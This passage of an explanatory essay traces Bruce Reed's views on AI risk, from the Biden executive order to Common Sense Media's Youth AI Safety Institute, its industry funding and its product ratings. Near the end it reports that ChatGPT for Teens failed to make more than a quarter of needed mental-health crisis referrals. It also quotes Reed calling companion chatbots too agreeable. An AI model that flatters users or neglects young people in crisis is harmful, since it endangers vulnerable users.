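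Reed admitted that one of his fears had been exaggerated. He told Sidecar that criminals were using AI for scams, but not "on the scale that I anticipated", which surprised him because such scams seemed so easy. Scammers had approached elderly members of his own family, who were too hard of hearing to be fooled. The admission makes the rest of his account more believable, since someone trying to look farsighted would probably have left it out. Reed was also far less confident than Biden had been when signing the order. He doubted that laws or verification technology could give people firm protection soon, and advised them to warn one another.

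### Pandemics and human ruts

Asked what concerned him most, Reed told Sidecar that AI had some "theoretical downsides" that people could lose sleep over if they wanted to. He mentioned biological and chemical weapons, a targeted pandemic and cyberattacks, and added that AI would speed up defence as well as attack. In the near term he was more worried about people falling into "our usual ruts". He said social media was supposed to change the world but had mostly brought out human strengths and weaknesses, and that the worst harms from AI so far came from making social media more addictive.

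That ranking is compatible with the executive order, even though the order's firmest requirement dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An official can think a pandemic is unlikely soon and still want to know whether a model could help someone start one. Reed was also describing his worries in 2025, not in 2023.

Reed sounded less relaxed in May 2026, after Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos model. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) for the website Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, he no longer used the word "theoretical". He said that such powerful models could pose "enormous" national security challenges, and called AI the most powerful technology ever invented.

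### Social media again

The comparison with social media comes up in all of these interviews. Reed argued to Mashable that there was little time to protect children before AI companies' business practices became entrenched. He said social media companies had ignored children's privacy and safety, causing a youth mental health crisis. Mashable noted that some experts doubt that social media caused the rise in mental illness. If they are right, the comparison is much weaker, although Reed's concern about entrenched companies would still apply.

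Hendrix asked whether it was already too late, given that hundreds of millions of people were using AI. Reed replied that the country was "in the process of making the same mistake" but could still avoid it. He put much of the blame on Washington, which he called "largely absent", and said that industry pressure made every fight in a state legislature difficult. He also argued that safety was in the companies' interest, because most Americans see AI in light of their experience with social media and people will resist it unless they believe it is safe.

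Here Reed states in his own words the lesson that AP had attributed to Biden. This is direct evidence only of what he thought in 2026. But he had attacked the platforms' legal protection in 2020 and was comparing AI with social media within weeks of joining Common Sense, so the comparison very likely occurred to him in 2023 too.

He draws a similar lesson from computers in schools, which the 2023 accounts don't mention. At a June 2026 event, which OpenAI published as *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026), he recalled running a foundation that pushed hard for more classroom technology. He said it had worked in some places, but only when the goal was very clear. The transcript mixes up the two speakers, but only Reed had run such a foundation. He also said that AI platforms should be tested before they go on the market, and that people would regret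 valuing speed above human agency. These are his latest known remarks on the subject.

### What company leaders told him

Reed gave Hendrix another explanation for the 2023 commitments. He said he learned in government that AI executives "recognized how fragile their enterprise is" and saw the wider risks to society and national security, and that they agreed to test their products and share the results because it made sense to them. He had told Sidecar that the companies were not allowed to set common practices among themselves, so the White House became "the table they could gather around".

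Reed told the story to explain why the companies cooperated, not to explain his own urgency, although an official who hears such worries from the people building the technology has good reason to hurry. The executives also had an interest in seeming responsible at the White House, and promises they had helped shape were easier for them to accept than a law.

Reed does not mention *The Coming Wave* or the Mission: Impossible film in any of these interviews or in an essay he published in May 2026, though no interviewer asked him about either.

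### The move to children's safety

On 31 March 2025 Common Sense Media announced that Reed would lead its work on AI. He told Sidecar that his party was out of office in Washington and that protecting children online was one of the few issues Americans agreed on. He began with state law, and his team backed two California bills, according to the Mashable interview. One was to measure the risks AI products pose to young users, and the other was to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. He hoped a strong California law could become the national standard, as the state's 2018 privacy law had.

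His main concern was AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend. He told Sidecar that they were too agreeable, and that a third of children would rather talk to a chatbot than to a human. That overstates his employer's figures. Common Sense Media (2026) reported that nearly a third of teenagers found such conversations as satisfying as talking with real-life friends, or more so. That number is still worrying, but Reed's overstatement is a reason not to rely too heavily on the details of his recollections.

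Common Sense launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026, with an annual budget of $20 million. The institute sets standards for products that children use, tests the products against them and publishes the results. It also plans to release tests that developers can run on their own models. Reed told Hendrix that about a dozen national safety institutes already existed, but they concentrated on national security and existential risks, and none focused on immediate harm to children. Two months later, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said it would do research with the institute (*Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, 2026).

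Hendrix introduced Reed as the institute's leader, but according to the launch announcement, the institute was still looking for its first executive director. By October, Tom Siegel, a former Google executive, had the job. Reed was head of AI at Common Sense and one of the institute's chief advocates.

He made the case for it in Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, an essay that relies on older safety tests:

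- **Cars.** Crash-test ratings showed buyers which cars were safe and pushed manufacturers to improve them.
- **Pyjamas.** Within a decade of the Consumer Product Safety Commission starting to test their fire resistance, deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year.
- **Hairdryers.** After a testing organisation toughened its standards in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years.

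The numbers are impressive, but the comparison is imperfect. A chatbot's answers depend on the conversation, and its maker can change the product overnight, as Hendrix pointed out. Reed accepted that this was a big technical challenge but thought agreeing on what was acceptable for children would be harder. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can also force dangerous products off the market, while the institute can only publish its findings. Reed concedes this in his essay, describing the work as "evaluation, not regulation" and leaving enforceable rules to the states and the federal government.

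Reed's job may well have changed how he explains his earlier motives. The social media comparison is now his employer's standard message. Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general on the Common Sense board, used it at the institute's launch, and in October Luscombe (2026) reported on a Common Sense summit about AI and children in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*. Reed had held similar views for years before he took the job. But working on companion chatbots every day would naturally make him remember the threat to children best, and he may give less room to the security fears that shaped much of the executive order.

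### Whether the administration was too cautious

President Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 ended the safety-testing rules that Reed had helped write. Some critics thought the order had threatened the industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described a meeting with Biden officials about AI as "absolutely horrifying" and said it helped persuade him to support Trump. Reed, who had been in meetings with Andreessen, told Mashable that nothing like that had happened. "We didn't have the regulatory authority to overreach, even if we wanted to," he said. He suspected that investors like Andreessen were really angry about the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, but that is a guess about their motives and doesn't answer their complaint.

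Pirate Wires, a technology publication, is more measured in its criticism. It credits the Biden White House with an enormous amount of work but says that its policymaking "began in fear of AI", put safety first and took a long time to address America's lead over China. Reed's story about Biden and deepfakes partly supports the point about fear. But he also told Sidecar that Cabinet members' excitement about AI helped make the order, as far as he could tell, the longest in American history.

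Reed's main reply is that the order "was never a heavy handed regulation", only a code of best practices. He is right that it was not heavy-handed, since officials could not block a model's release. But he exaggerated when he told Hendrix that the companies had voluntarily agreed to all the administration's guardrails on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The order made reporting compulsory, even for developers that had made no voluntary commitments.

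The order was light, which makes it easier to question what it achieved. "As far as I know, absolutely nothing," wrote the technology blogger Gruber (2026). Reed said on Sidecar that many of its measures were still in effect, but gave no examples. By May 2026 he had a better answer, saying that the Trump administration was reviving advance review of the most powerful models after the release of Claude Mythos, a year after Vice President Vance had dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing". The reversal makes it harder to call pre-release testing an overreaction, though it doesn't prove that Biden's version worked.

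### Money from AI companies

Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, alongside charities and wealthy individuals. The institute acknowledges on its website that some of its funders make products it tests. Gruber wished it luck but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

When Hendrix raised the conflict of interest, Reed said the companies "have no say in the tests and the results", or in what the institute publishes. He said Common Sense had spent twenty years earning its independence and that companies regularly yelled at it over their ratings. He would have liked the government to do the testing, but thought the current one did not want to. The institute also bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board.

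These rules do more to protect individual findings than to reduce the institute's dependence on its funders' goodwill. A company can have influence without editing a report if the staff know that it might not renew its grant. A sceptic could also point to Reed's June appearance at the OpenAI event, where he chatted with Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive and a friend from the Clinton years.

The institute's treatment of OpenAI, one of its funders, is more reassuring. In October 2026 it rated the company's new ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute*. Grok, whose maker is not among the institute's listed funders, received the same rating. To assess ChatGPT for Teens, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers, and child psychiatrists and a paediatrician reviewed the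 responses. In conversations about mental health crises, the chatbot failed to make more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. OpenAI disputed the findings.
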